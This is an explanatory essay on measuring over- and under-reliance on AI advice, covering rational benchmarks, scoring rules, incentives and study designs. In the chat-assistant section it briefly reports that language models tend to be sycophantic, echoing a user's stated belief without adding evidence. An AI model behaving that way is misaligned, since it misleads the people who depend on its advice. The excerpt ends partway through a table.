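A score below the benchmark doesn't prove that the benchmark is complete. Suppose a doctor overrides the AI for every patient without the sign and, on a whim, for half of the patients with it, and scores 54 on average. She has valuable private information but uses it badly, so comparing her 54 with the benchmark's 70 would not reveal that she has it.

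### When the benchmark includes too much

If the benchmark includes the scanned attachment, the doctor appears to over-rely on the AI for eight patients. A warning not to trust the AI wouldn't help her, because nothing she knew distinguished those eight from the 52 others she was right to treat. The same problem arises if the benchmark includes evidence she had but could not process, such as a texture in the X-ray too faint for the human eye.

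The difference between 86 and 90 is still worth knowing because it shows how much the hospital could gain by putting the test result where the doctor would see it. Guo and colleagues measure this kind of gain by taking the best payoff possible from people's existing decisions together with the new signal, then subtracting the best payoff possible from those decisions alone. A large gain is a reason to change what the doctor sees, while a small one means either that the signal has little bearing on the decision or that people are already using it.

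The ideal decision-maker also knows how often each combination of signals goes with each outcome, but a study participant may have had no way to learn this. Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment on booking flights in which participants see a model's prediction of delay and a figure labelled as its confidence. The participants know that the model is 80% accurate, but not how often flights are late or exactly what the confidence figure refers to. Even a perfectly rational participant could not work out the chance of a delay, so the researchers can't attribute a bad booking to over-reliance.

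Many real studies have this flaw. Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, of which 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, to identify the best decision. When a study conveys the frequencies through a sample of solved cases, Hullman and colleagues recommend a benchmark based on what a rational person would infer from that sample. An evaluator can also calculate the benchmark based on the true frequencies. The difference between the two is the payoff a rational person would lose by knowing the AI only from the sample, so it shouldn't be counted as the participant's error.

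Not knowing how good an AI is can make it reasonable to ignore it. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a forecaster who sees an AI's forecast and aims for the smallest squared error. If she knows how both forecasts relate to the truth, she gains from any AI forecast that isn't redundant. If she is unsure how closely the AI's forecasts track the truth, she can be certain of gaining only when

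γ < δ × (share of the variation in her own forecasts that is noise)

Here δ is the lowest covariance she considers possible between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and γ is the highest she considers possible between the AI's errors and her own. For an expert whose forecasts are one-tenth noise, γ must be less than a tenth of δ. If she can't rule out a higher value, ignoring the AI's forecast is cautious, although a benchmark built with full knowledge would count it as under-reliance.

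### Why separate figures for the person and the AI are not enough

Evaluators often have the AI's accuracy from its developer and the doctors' accuracy from an earlier audit. These two figures aren't enough to determine the benchmark, because it also depends on whether the doctors and the AI make mistakes on the same cases.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, give examples in which the average loss is always 0.75 for the human and 0.5 for the algorithm. Each example has two equally common types of case:

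| | Human's loss | Algorithm's loss | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A, type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Example A, type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Example B, type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Example B, type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

Someone who always used the better of the human's and the algorithm's predictions in each case would have an average loss of 0.425 in example A and 0.275 in example B. Combining the two predictions with the same imperfect weighting gives an average loss of 0.53 in A, which is worse than the algorithm alone, and 0.45 in B, which is better than either alone. An evaluator who saw only the separate average losses of the human and the algorithm would expect the same result in both examples.

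Calibration doesn't solve the problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) notes that a model can be calibrated on average while giving its correct and incorrect predictions the same confidence, and finds that this happens in some datasets. An AI that assigns 70% to all 100 patients is an extreme case. Even two informative, calibrated estimates don't determine the right answer. In the rare-disease example, the two estimates of 17% justify an estimate of 80% only if they rest on independent evidence.

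The evaluator needs the joint distribution of advice, private signal and outcome, which gives the frequency of every combination. This requires recording all three for the same cases.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that calibration alone guarantees little. They consider two or more agents who each state a calibrated probability, and a fixed rule that turns those probabilities into a yes or a no, with all errors counting equally. They call a rule "reliable" if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent in every possible setting.

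That is a low standard, yet the theorem shows that a reliable rule must always follow the same agent. The only exceptions are when another agent is completely certain, or when the chosen agent says exactly 50% and the rule has to break the tie.

The proof constructs a setting in which any other rule fails. Here is such a setting for the rule "average the two probabilities and diagnose disease if the result is above 50%":

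| Patients | Condition | AI | Doctor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Healthy | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| 70 | Diseased | 70% | 100% | 85% |
| 20 | Diseased | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 30 | Healthy | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| 70 | Diseased | 100% | 70% | 85% |
| 20 | Diseased | 40% | 100% | 70% |

The AI and the doctor are both calibrated. The AI assigns a 70% chance of disease to 100 patients, of whom 70 are diseased, and a 40% chance to 50 patients, of whom 20 are diseased. The same is true of the doctor. Each of them alone is right about 190 of the 240 patients. The averaging rule diagnoses disease in everyone and is right about 180. Someone who knew the joint distribution would be right about all 240, because in this setting a patient given 70% by one and 40% by the other is always healthy.

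The AI's 70% is correct for the whole group of patients who receive it, but not for the subgroup to whom the doctor gives 40%. For the same reason, high confidence alone doesn't qualify as an exception. A calibrated 95% can be badly wrong in exactly the cases where the other agent disagrees, whereas no further evidence can change a calibrated 100%. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other overrule only obvious mistakes. Some sports already let software make calls when it is certain, as tennis does with line calls.

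The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every setting. People and AI can still do better together, and a rule that fails in the table above may work well on a particular ward. The doctor who scores 78 can beat the AI because she knows part of the joint distribution: what the missing sign means for patients at 70%. Peng and colleagues note that methods of combining predictions succeed when they can rely on such knowledge or on independent errors. The theorem also applies only to yes-or-no answers scored by accuracy. Under squared error, averaging the probabilities never does worse than the less accurate agent. Peng and colleagues leave open the case of more than two answers.

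An evaluator therefore can't expect people who have seen only two calibrated numbers to know how to combine them. They need past cases with outcomes, or an explanation of the evidence behind each number.

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also points out that in yes-or-no problems, a combined probability that always lies between the two original ones can't beat the better of them in any single case. It can still beat both on average, as in example B, when each party is better at a different type of case. But if both original probabilities are 17%, a combined probability restricted in this way can't reach 80%, so a benchmark shouldn't have this restriction.

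### Chat assistants

A doctor's observations stay private when a program reads an X-ray and displays a number, but they may stop being private once she types them into a chat assistant.

Suppose the assistant estimates a 70% chance of infection and recommends the drug. The doctor types that the patient looks well and has no cough, and the assistant lowers its estimate to 50% and recommends going without the drug. The doctor then sends the patient home without it. She followed the assistant's final advice, but an evaluator who compares her decision with the first message would wrongly record an override. An evaluator who still treats the patient's appearance as private information would count it twice, because the assistant's revised estimate already reflects it.

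The evaluator therefore has to state when the information set is fixed. To judge the final decision, the natural moment is just before the user makes it. The set should include everything she knows, whether or not she typed it, and everything the assistant has told her. Typing in an observation doesn't change what she knows, so it doesn't change this benchmark unless the assistant's reply adds something new. It does raise the benchmark for the advice alone, since the advice now reflects her observation. An observation that the assistant disregards still counts as private. One way to check is to rerun the conversation without the observation and see whether the advice changes.

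She has to give her first answer before the conversation starts. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that language models tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with what users already believe. If she writes that she doubts it is an infection and the assistant agrees, it may just be repeating her view without adding evidence. The conversation can also give her new private information, for example if the assistant asks whether the patient is breathless and she goes to check.

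Sharing her reasoning with the assistant won't necessarily make its errors less like her own, either. Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models on a set of questions and found a correlation of 0.96 between the human and model errors. When they gave the model the human's rationale and asked it to reason differently, the correlation was 0.99.

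## Step two: choose the scoring rule

The benchmarks for the lung-infection doctor gave her one point for each correct decision and none for each incorrect one. This rule makes a missed infection as bad as an unneeded course of treatment, which is rarely true. The same decisions, based on the same information, can show perfect reliance on the AI under this rule and far too little reliance under a rule that weights the two errors differently.

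### From costs to a threshold

Write M for the cost of a miss, F for the cost of a false alarm and p for the probability of disease given everything the doctor knows. Treating the patient costs (1 − p) × F on average, and not treating costs p × M. Treating is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

This fraction is the action threshold. It is 50% when the two errors are equally bad. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a missed cancer that does four times as much harm as an unnecessary invasive procedure, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%. The relative harm of the two errors can also be calculated from the threshold. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* points out that a doctor who treats anyone with at least a 5% risk is acting as if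 an untreated disease were 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. Clinicians who can't put numbers on M and F may find it easier to say at what risk they would treat.

M and F are extra losses compared with the right decision for the same patient. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) starts from the loss due to treatment, which everyone who is treated bears, and the loss due to untreated disease. If the treatment loss is 1 unit and the untreated disease loss is 5, the extra loss from a miss is only 4, because the patient was spared the treatment.

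In prostate cancer, a miss can mean death and an unnecessary treatment can cause erectile dysfunction. Flores and colleagues point out that scoring by accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, amounts to assuming that erectile dysfunction is half as bad as death. They surveyed papers from three 2024 conferences with a language model's help and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

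### The 100 patients with unequal costs

In the earlier example, the AI gives 100 patients a 70% chance of disease, and the doctor overrides it for the 40 without the sign. Suppose that a miss is now four times as bad as a false alarm:

| | Misses | False alarms | Cost if errors are equally bad | Cost if a miss is four times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI for everyone | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
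| Override it for the 40 without the sign | 16 | 6 | 22 | 70 |

The overrides reduce total loss by 8 units when the two errors are weighted equally, but increase it by 40 under the new weights. A patient without the sign still has a 40% chance of disease, but leaving that patient untreated now has an expected loss of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, compared with 0.6 for treating. All 40 overrides are therefore under-reliance, and each adds 1 unit of loss. The doctor judged every patient's chance of disease correctly but acted as if the threshold for treatment were 50% when it is 20%.

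Medical researchers often make this comparison with net benefit, which is the number of diseased patients treated minus F / M times the number of healthy patients treated. The result is usually divided by the total number of patients. Before that division, following the AI for these 100 patients gives 70 − 30/4 = 62.5, and overriding it gives 54 − 6/4 = 52.5. The difference equals 10 avoided misses, or the same 40 units.

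The developer of a program that displays only "treat" or "don't treat" has already chosen a risk threshold for treatment. Suppose the developer chose 50%, the hospital's costs imply 20%, and a patient has a 30% risk. The program recommends against treatment, but even a doctor with no private information should override it. An evaluator who sees only the recommendation could easily mistake this override for evidence that the doctor had private information.

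The threshold formula also assumes that treating one patient doesn't use up what another needs. Flores and colleagues distinguish independent decisions from those with a fixed quota, such as allocating intensive-care beds. If the hospital has only 60 doses for these 100 patients, the doctor should give them to the 60 with the sign, which leaves 16 diseased patients untreated. Someone who has only the AI's advice can't tell the patients apart and would leave 28 untreated on average.

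### What private information is worth

Without a quota, the sign is worth 8 correct decisions per 100 patients when the errors are equally bad, and nothing when a miss is four times as bad. To compare more thresholds, it helps to scale F and M so that they always add up to 2. The last three columns are totals for the 100 patients, assuming the best use of the information:

| Action threshold | False alarm costs | Miss costs | Cost with AI alone | Cost with AI and sign | Value of the sign |
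|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 1.6 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 42 | 18 | 24 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 28 | 16 | 12 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 14 | 14 | 0 |

The sign has no value at thresholds below 40%, where the doctor should treat everyone whatever she sees, or above 90%, where she should treat no one. It is most valuable at 70%, where someone with only the AI's advice would have no reason to prefer treating to not treating.

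An evaluator can also score the doctor's stated probabilities by their squared error, a rule called the Brier score. Stating 70% for every patient gives an expected score of 0.21, as it did for the lung patients. With the sign, it is

0.6 × (0.9 × 0.1) + 0.4 × (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.15.

The fall of 0.06 per patient, or 6 per 100, equals the average value of the sign over all thresholds from 0% to 100%, and this equality holds in general. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) plots a forecaster's average loss against the threshold, with losses scaled in the same way. This plot is called a Murphy curve, and the area under it is the Brier score.

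### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule for probabilities is proper if people get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Someone who believes the probability is p and reports x expects a Brier score of

p × (1 − x)² + (1 − p) × x² = p × (1 − p) + (x − p)²

This is lowest when x equals p. Any other report does worse, which makes the rule strictly proper.

Absolute error, the distance between the report and the outcome, isn't a proper scoring rule. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects an error of 0.42 if they report 70% but only 0.30 if they report 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Guo and colleagues therefore used the Brier score when they reanalysed an experiment on spotting deepfake videos that Groh and colleagues had scored by absolute error.

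A score for yes-or-no decisions is proper but not strictly proper because, as Dimitriadis and colleagues explain, it can't distinguish between probabilities on the same side of the threshold. This can hide private information completely. At a threshold of 20%, a doctor who checks for the sign should treat all 100 patients, and so should a colleague who never looks for it. If the evaluator asks for probabilities, the colleague says 70% for every patient, while the doctor says 90% for some and 40% for others. The doctor's answers show that she knows something the AI doesn't, although it makes no difference to this decision. An evaluator needs people's probabilities as well as the costs of the decision to find out whether they have private information and whether it is useful.

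Strictly proper rules can rank the same forecasters differently. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so the penalty is infinite if that probability was zero. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare forecasts of solar flares from several institutions. The Korean Space Weather Agency (0.184) beat Trinity College Dublin (0.193) on the Brier score, but the Korean agency's average logarithmic penalty was infinite. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten's complaint that the logarithmic rule treats a mistaken zero as "an unforgivable sin". The Brier score is safer for scoring people, because a single careless "0%" can't make someone's average penalty infinite.

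### When people disagree about the costs

The same error can be more serious for one patient than for another. Guo and colleagues mention that doctors penalise a miss differently for younger and older patients. If the difference is known, an evaluator can use a separate threshold for each group. If doctors, patients and managers disagree about how serious an error is, the evaluator can check whether the conclusion holds at every threshold.

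Checking every threshold covers more than yes-or-no decisions, because a signal that is at least as valuable as another at every threshold is also at least as valuable under every proper scoring rule. This follows from a 1989 result by the statistician Mark Schervish, who showed that every proper scoring rule is a mixture of errors weighted by different costs. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) applies this result to medical models. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and the logarithmic score gives extra weight to those near 0% and 100%.

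This comparison is also a test of David Blackwell's 1951 ordering, in which one signal is more informative than another if a person who makes the best use of it does at least as well in every possible decision problem. Guo and colleagues cite a proof by Hu and Wu that checking the threshold rules is enough when the outcome is yes or no. They applied the test to five image models for detecting heart dysfunction from chest X-rays, using 12,229 images and thresholds one percentage point apart. VisionTransformer was the most informative at every threshold and Inception v3 the least. A hospital could choose between those two without first deciding how to weigh missed cases against false alarms, although the differences were slight and the order might change with another hospital's patients.

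Often neither signal wins everywhere. Suppose a blood test is negative for 10 of the 100 patients, of whom 1 has the disease, and positive for the other 90, of whom 69 do. The lowest possible costs are:

| | AI alone | AI and sign | AI and blood test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A miss is four times as bad | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| Errors are equally bad | 30 | 22 | 22 |
| A false alarm is four times as bad | 70 | 40 | 70 |

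Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank the sign and the blood test. In such cases the Murphy curves cross, and *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) notes that one can construct two proper scoring rules that rank the forecasts differently. An evaluator who reports only that one is better has made an assumption about how much each kind of error matters.

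The blood test is at least as valuable as the sign at every threshold up to 50%, and the sign is at least as valuable as the test at every threshold from 50% up. So people who agree that a miss is at least as bad as a false alarm can prefer the test without agreeing on how much worse a miss is.

If the curves cross within the disputed range of thresholds, Flores and colleagues suggest averaging over that range alone. With thresholds from 20% to 60% equally plausible and costs scaled as before, the sign is worth 4 units per 100 patients and the test 6. This approach also answers the objection that the ordinary Brier score gives weight to thresholds no clinician would consider. In the example, the sign improves the Brier score by 0.06, but it is useless to a hospital whose threshold is certainly below 40%.

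Evaluators can state judgements of reliance in the same way. The doctor's 40 overrides are correct if a miss is less than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and under-reliance if it is more. An evaluator can report this break-even ratio and let readers decide how much worse a miss is. Some behaviour is wrong at any ratio, provided the ratio is the same for all patients, such as treating patients without the sign while sending home those who have it. Evaluators should write down the ratio, or a range of ratios, before they see the decisions, so that they can't pick one that produces the verdict they prefer.

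### When the person has other incentives

A person can know how seriously a hospital or company takes each kind of error and still weigh the errors differently. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) model a company that loses one amount when a manager turns down a good applicant and another when he hires a bad one. The manager has private information about applicants, but he may also have preferences the company doesn't share, such as hiring people he gets along with. The company can't tell from its records whether he overrode a recommendation because of such a preference or because of something he learned in the interview.

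Fear of blame can have a similar effect. Suppose a hospital considers both errors equally bad, but a doctor expects twice as much blame for a miss after overriding the AI as for any other error. For a patient without the sign, her expected penalty is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 if she overrides the AI and 0.6 if she follows it, so she follows it. This is the best choice under her own penalties, but the hospital's scoring rule counts it as over-reliance, with an average loss of 0.2 per patient.

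Thinking a case through also takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that someone who wants the best expected payoff will accept the AI's advice when

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort / (reward for a correct answer + penalty for a wrong one)

If a correct answer pays 6p, a wrong one pays nothing and solving the problem takes effort worth 1p, a person who would be right 75% of the time will follow an AI that is right 60% of the time. Following the AI earns 3.6p on average, while solving the problem earns 3.5p after subtracting the effort. Holstein and colleagues call this over-reliance but stress that it is rational. Whether an evaluator should also call it over-reliance depends on who benefits from the saved effort. If a doctor uses the minutes she saves to see another patient, the hospital benefits too, so its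 scoring rule should count the effort, but it probably shouldn't if she uses them to go home early.

Experimenters can create a mismatch themselves by paying people for one thing and scoring them on another. Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people to classify up to 30 distorted images in five minutes, choosing each time between accepting the AI's answer and solving the image themselves. One group earned 6p for any correct answer. A second group earned 6p for a correct answer they had worked out themselves, but only 3p for one they had accepted from the AI. In that group, a person with a 50% chance of being right alone and an 80% chance with the AI could expect 3p from solving and 2.4p from accepting, ignoring the extra time that solving takes. The second group accepted the AI's answer 13.0% of the time, compared with 50.5% in the first group, and its accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 64.3%.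 An evaluator who scored only accuracy might conclude that the second group distrusted the AI, when they were responding to their pay.

The bonus also distorted the measure of reliance. Some participants said they chose to solve an image even when they agreed with the AI, to collect the extra money. Holstein and colleagues also tried a 6p bonus, available only when the AI's confidence was low. Accuracy rose to 65.3%, but people accepted the AI's advice less often on images where it was the better classifier.

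### Looking as if you need the AI

Reputation can change behaviour even when the employer asks only for accuracy. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers on the online labour platform Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. The freelancers gave a first answer, saw the recommendation of an AI they knew to be 85% accurate, and could then switch to it. The job paid $10, and 30% of workers would be invited back at $20, with a personnel specialist's ratings guiding the selection.

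Almog randomly varied what the specialist would see about each worker. The specialist would see only final accuracy for a third of the workers, and would also see how often the others had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist was instructed to judge who would be most accurate at the same task, again with the AI's help.

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
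| Switched to the AI, share of all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched to the AI, share of images where it disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose switching was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at spotting bad advice. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches in the other group's data, the gain from using the AI fell to 20.4 percentage points, almost exactly the visible group's 20.3.

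Almog explains the change by saying that people need to be less confident in their own answer before they adopt advice. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches when her confidence in her first answer is at or below κ, the AI's chance of being right. If she expects the specialist to rate her lower for switching, she switches only at or below κ − λ, where λ is the penalty for one switch, measured in correct answers. When her confidence is between those two levels, she keeps her first answer even though she knows the AI's is more likely to be right.

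Her fear had some basis. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another's records, with pay that depended only on accuracy. Ratings rose by about one point for each extra percentage point of accuracy and fell by 0.36 points for each extra percentage point of switching. Telling workers that the specialist had been assured of their good track records did not change how often they switched.

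By the employer's scoring rule, these workers under-relied on the AI and lost 2.7 correct answers per 100 images. It is less clear whether they were responding sensibly to other incentives. They made 4.3 fewer switches per 100 images, losing about 0.6 correct answers for each switch they avoided. If the specialist rated people as the returning workers did, avoiding a switch was worth only 0.36 of a correct answer, so the visible group lowered its own ratings. But the workers may have expected a harsher specialist, and both estimates are uncertain. Either way, a course on the AI's accuracy would be an odd remedy, since the workers already had that figure. The employer could instead stop showing evaluators how often each worker switches.

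## Step three: collect data that capture the private information

To compare a person's decisions with the rational benchmark, an evaluator needs four facts about each case: the AI's advice, the person's private information, the final decision and the outcome. Software usually stores the advice and the decision, and the outcome often appears in the records later. Hardly any system stores the private information, such as what a doctor noticed when the patient walked in, so the evaluator has to design the study to capture it.

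Four designs are common, and a single study can combine them:

| Design | What the evaluator can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a first answer before showing the advice | What the person would have decided alone, and how far the advice moved them | The answer mixes private information with skill, and people may cling to it |
| Give people a signal that the experimenter controls | What the private information was worth in each case | An artificial signal may be easier or harder to use than real knowledge |
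| Ask how far the AI's forecast should be adjusted | The private information separately from the rest of the person's judgement | The person has to know what the AI used |
| Grant or withhold context at random | How much the context improves decisions when skill stays the same | Some knowledge can't be withheld |

### Asking for a first answer

If the outcome is yes or no, people should give their first answer as a probability. With only yes-or-no answers, 15 of the lung-infection doctor's good decisions looked like over-reliance. Paying people by the Brier score gives them a reason to report what they believe.

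When the outcome is a quantity, a single estimate can also fail to show how strong a person's private information is. Suppose two shop managers each expect to sell 130 units and then receive a forecast of 100. One has a signed order from a school for the extra 30 units, and the other has a hunch that the weather will be good. The first manager should hardly change their estimate and the second should probably move most of the way to the forecast, but their initial estimates are identical. The evaluator can tell them apart by also asking each for a range that they are 80% sure will contain the sales figure.

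Asking for a first answer can change the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. A doctor who has just typed "20%" may anchor on it, staying too close to that number when she revises. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, summarise earlier research in which people moved toward another person's advice but gave too much weight to their own initial judgement. To measure the effect of asking, an evaluator can ask a random half of the participants for a first answer. If doctors who gave a first answer follow the AI for 70% of patients and the rest follow it for 80%, asking is reducing reliance.

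First answers also miss anything the person notices later. After seeing a recommendation to treat, a doctor may look at the X-ray again and spot a shadow she had overlooked. Her final decision rests on evidence that her first answer didn't reflect. An experimenter can prevent this by closing the case file before showing the advice, although doctors don't work that way. On a ward, the evaluator can at least log which parts of the record the doctor reopens.

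### Weight on advice

The usual measure for numerical forecasts is the weight of advice, also called the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (advice − first forecast)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. The weight is undefined when the first forecast equals the advice, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) notes in an experiment on predicting apartment prices. It is also unstable when the two are close. For example, a manager who first forecasts 99, receives advice of 100, and then forecasts 103 has a weight of 4.

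*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* also warns that the weight may not be comparable between groups who see a model presented differently. One reason is that people who can see how a model works may learn to predict as it does, so their first answers move closer to its advice. Suppose the advice is 100 and two people finish at 90. One started at 60, so her weight is 30/40, or 0.75. The other started at 80 because she had learned from the model, so her weight is 10/20, or 0.5.

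Choi and colleagues use a measure that an evaluator could calculate without any first answers. They asked 400 employed adults in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Each participant then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, chosen at random, and could revise their own. One portfolio was aggressive and the other conservative. The researchers placed every final portfolio on a scale from 0 (the conservative recommendation) to 1 (the aggressive one) and compared the averages of the two groups:

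pass-through = (average final position with aggressive advice − average final position with conservative advice) / (1 − 0)

The pass-through was about 37%. What people would have chosen without the advice doesn't affect this figure on average, because the advice they saw was randomly assigned. If everyone gives the advice the same weight, the pass-through equals that weight.

An average of 37% could mean that everyone moves about a third of the way toward the advice, or that about a third of people adopt it completely. Choi and colleagues collected initial portfolios, so they could check which was happening. They found that 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and that those who did made about half of the suggested change. A hospital could use the same method with hypothetical patients, but it shouldn't give doctors a recommendation it believes to be worse for a real patient.

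Neither the weight on advice nor the pass-through shows whether people adjusted their answers by the right amount. To judge that, the evaluator has to know how useful their private information was.

### Planting a signal

An experimenter can know its worth exactly by inventing the private information. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong did this in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. They asked participants to predict demand for products that followed the equation

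demand = 131 + 1.6 × public feature + 0.75 × private feature + noise

The algorithm saw only the public feature. (The equation and the participant numbers below come from an earlier working paper. The percentages match the version that the journal *Management Science* published online in 2025.)

To see how the model works, suppose that the private feature averages 40 and is unrelated to the public one. For a product with a public feature of 50, the algorithm can do no better than assume the average for the feature it can't see, so it predicts 131 + 80 + 30 = 241. If the private feature is actually 60, the best forecast is 131 + 80 + 45 = 256. In general,

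best forecast = algorithm's forecast + 0.75 × (private feature − its average)

The last term is the correction that the private information justifies. It is close to zero when the private feature is near its average and large when the feature is far from its average.

### Why no constant weight is right

Many people make their own forecast and then average it with the algorithm's. Their forecast reflects the private feature, but it also contains errors, including errors in using the public feature, which the algorithm already uses well. Averaging reduces the effect of those errors, but it reduces the effect of the private information in the same proportion.

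Write A for the algorithm's forecast, v for the correction that the private information justifies and e for the person's own error. Her first forecast is A + v + e. If she gives the algorithm a weight of w, her final forecast is

w × A + (1 − w) × (A + v + e) = A + (1 − w) × (v + e)

The best forecast is A + v. If her private information is worth nothing for this product, v is zero and she should adopt the algorithm's forecast completely. If she makes no errors, e is zero and she should ignore the algorithm.

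She can't see her own error in a particular case, but she can choose a weight that works well on average. If v and e are unrelated, and V and N are the averages of their squares, her average squared distance from the best forecast is

w² × V + (1 − w)² × N

which is lowest when w = N / (V + N). Suppose her errors are typically 15 units, so that N is 225. For half of the products the private feature shifts demand by 3 units up or down (V = 9), and for the other half by 30 (V = 900):

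| Policy | Weight on the algorithm, small shift | Weight on the algorithm, large shift | Squared error, small shift | Squared error, large shift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50% | 50% | 59 | 281 | 170 |
| Best constant weight | 33% | 33% | 102 | 199 | 150 |
| Best weight for each kind of product | 96% | 20% | 9 | 180 | 94 |

Even the best constant weight gives the algorithm far too little influence over the first half of the products and too much over the second. Varying the weight helps a lot, but she would do even better by letting the algorithm account for the public feature and adding only her correction. If her correction were perfect, her squared error would be zero for both kinds of product.

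### When the best forecast lies outside the interval

The best forecast can lie outside the range between two estimates, as it did when two estimates of 17% together justified 80%. In the earlier product example, the algorithm predicts 241 and the best forecast is 256. If the participant underestimates the effect of the public feature, she might make a first forecast of 236. No average of 236 and 241 comes close to 256, so she would need a weight on advice of (256 − 236) / (241 − 236) = 4 to reach it.

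Her private information points to demand that is 15 units higher, but her mistake about the public feature pulls her forecast below the algorithm's. An evaluator who had only these two forecasts would also wrongly infer that her private information points to lower demand.

The best forecast can be outside the interval even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 units. The manager and the algorithm both know about a public holiday, which adds 10. Only the manager knows about a school's order for 20, and only the algorithm has detected a trend that adds 8. The manager predicts 130 and the algorithm 118. If these effects add up, the best forecast is 138, which is higher than either prediction. The average of the two predictions is 124, because it includes the whole effect of the holiday but only half of the order and half of the trend.

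Panels of human forecasters have a related problem. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) explains that information they share can make their errors correlated, and that the resulting bias in their average doesn't shrink as the panel grows. The manager who works out that the answer is 138 has combined the evidence perfectly, so an evaluator should avoid treating any final forecast outside the interval as a mistake, or trimming weights to between 0 and 1 before analysing them.

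### What participants did

In their first experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues divided 359 participants into three groups. The private feature always mattered little for one group, always a lot for another, and varied in importance for the third. A constant weight can suit the first two groups if it is high for one and low for the other. Only participants in the third group needed to change their weight from product to product.

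They hardly did so, and gave the algorithm about the same weight in both kinds of case. The researchers call this naïve advice weighting, and it caused the 20% to 61% increase in prediction error mentioned earlier. An evaluator who looked only at the group's average weight could easily have missed the problem, because people under-relied on the algorithm when their private information was weak and over-relied on it when that information was strong, and these errors tend to offset each other in the average.

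To do better, people need to know which of their information is private. The second experiment, with 521 participants, tested two kinds of explanation. The 25% reduction in error came from telling people which feature the algorithm used, which the researchers call feature transparency. This worked even though participants couldn't see how the algorithm turned the feature into a prediction. Describing the algorithm's training data didn't help, probably because such a description may give people an idea of how good the algorithm is but doesn't show what is missing from a particular forecast.

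The published version adds a third experiment, in which Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to stop people from averaging. They encouraged participants to start from the algorithm's forecast and adjust it only for their private information. This reduced error by 34%.

Anyone collecting data on reliance should therefore record what people knew about the AI's inputs. Suppose two hospitals install the same program, and only one tells its doctors that the program reads nothing but the X-ray. If doctors at the other hospital follow the program too closely for patients who look well, they may think it has already taken their appearance into account. Without a record of what each hospital told its doctors, the evaluator might conclude that one group was simply more deferential.

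### Asking for the adjustment directly

A person's correction is easier to study if the evaluator asks for it. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose this in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, which deals with forecasts where a computer combines human judgement with data. They ask the person how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information that the person has and the algorithm doesn't use, and they call the answer the private information adjustment. This question replaces the usual request for the person's own prediction, which they call the direct forecast. For the product with a best forecast of 256, the ideal adjustment is +15.

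Their argument is based on random error. People are inconsistent and may judge the same evidence differently on different days. To make a direct forecast, they have to process both the public and the private information, and they add some error with each. The algorithm has already processed the public information consistently, so asking people to do it again only adds error.

A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the effect of the private information varies from product to product with a variance of 100. Without any human input, the algorithm's average squared error is also 100, leaving aside noise that nobody can predict. Let P be the variance of the person's random error in using public information and Q the variance of the error in using private information. An analyst takes the direct forecast and subtracts the algorithm's forecast. What remains is the private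 effect plus errors with a variance of P + Q. With the private information adjustment, the errors have a variance of only Q. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the private effect, and the analyst gives the remainder the best possible weight, the average squared error is

100 × N / (100 + N)

where N is P + Q for the direct forecast and Q for the adjustment.

| P | Q | Error with the direct forecast | Error with the adjustment |
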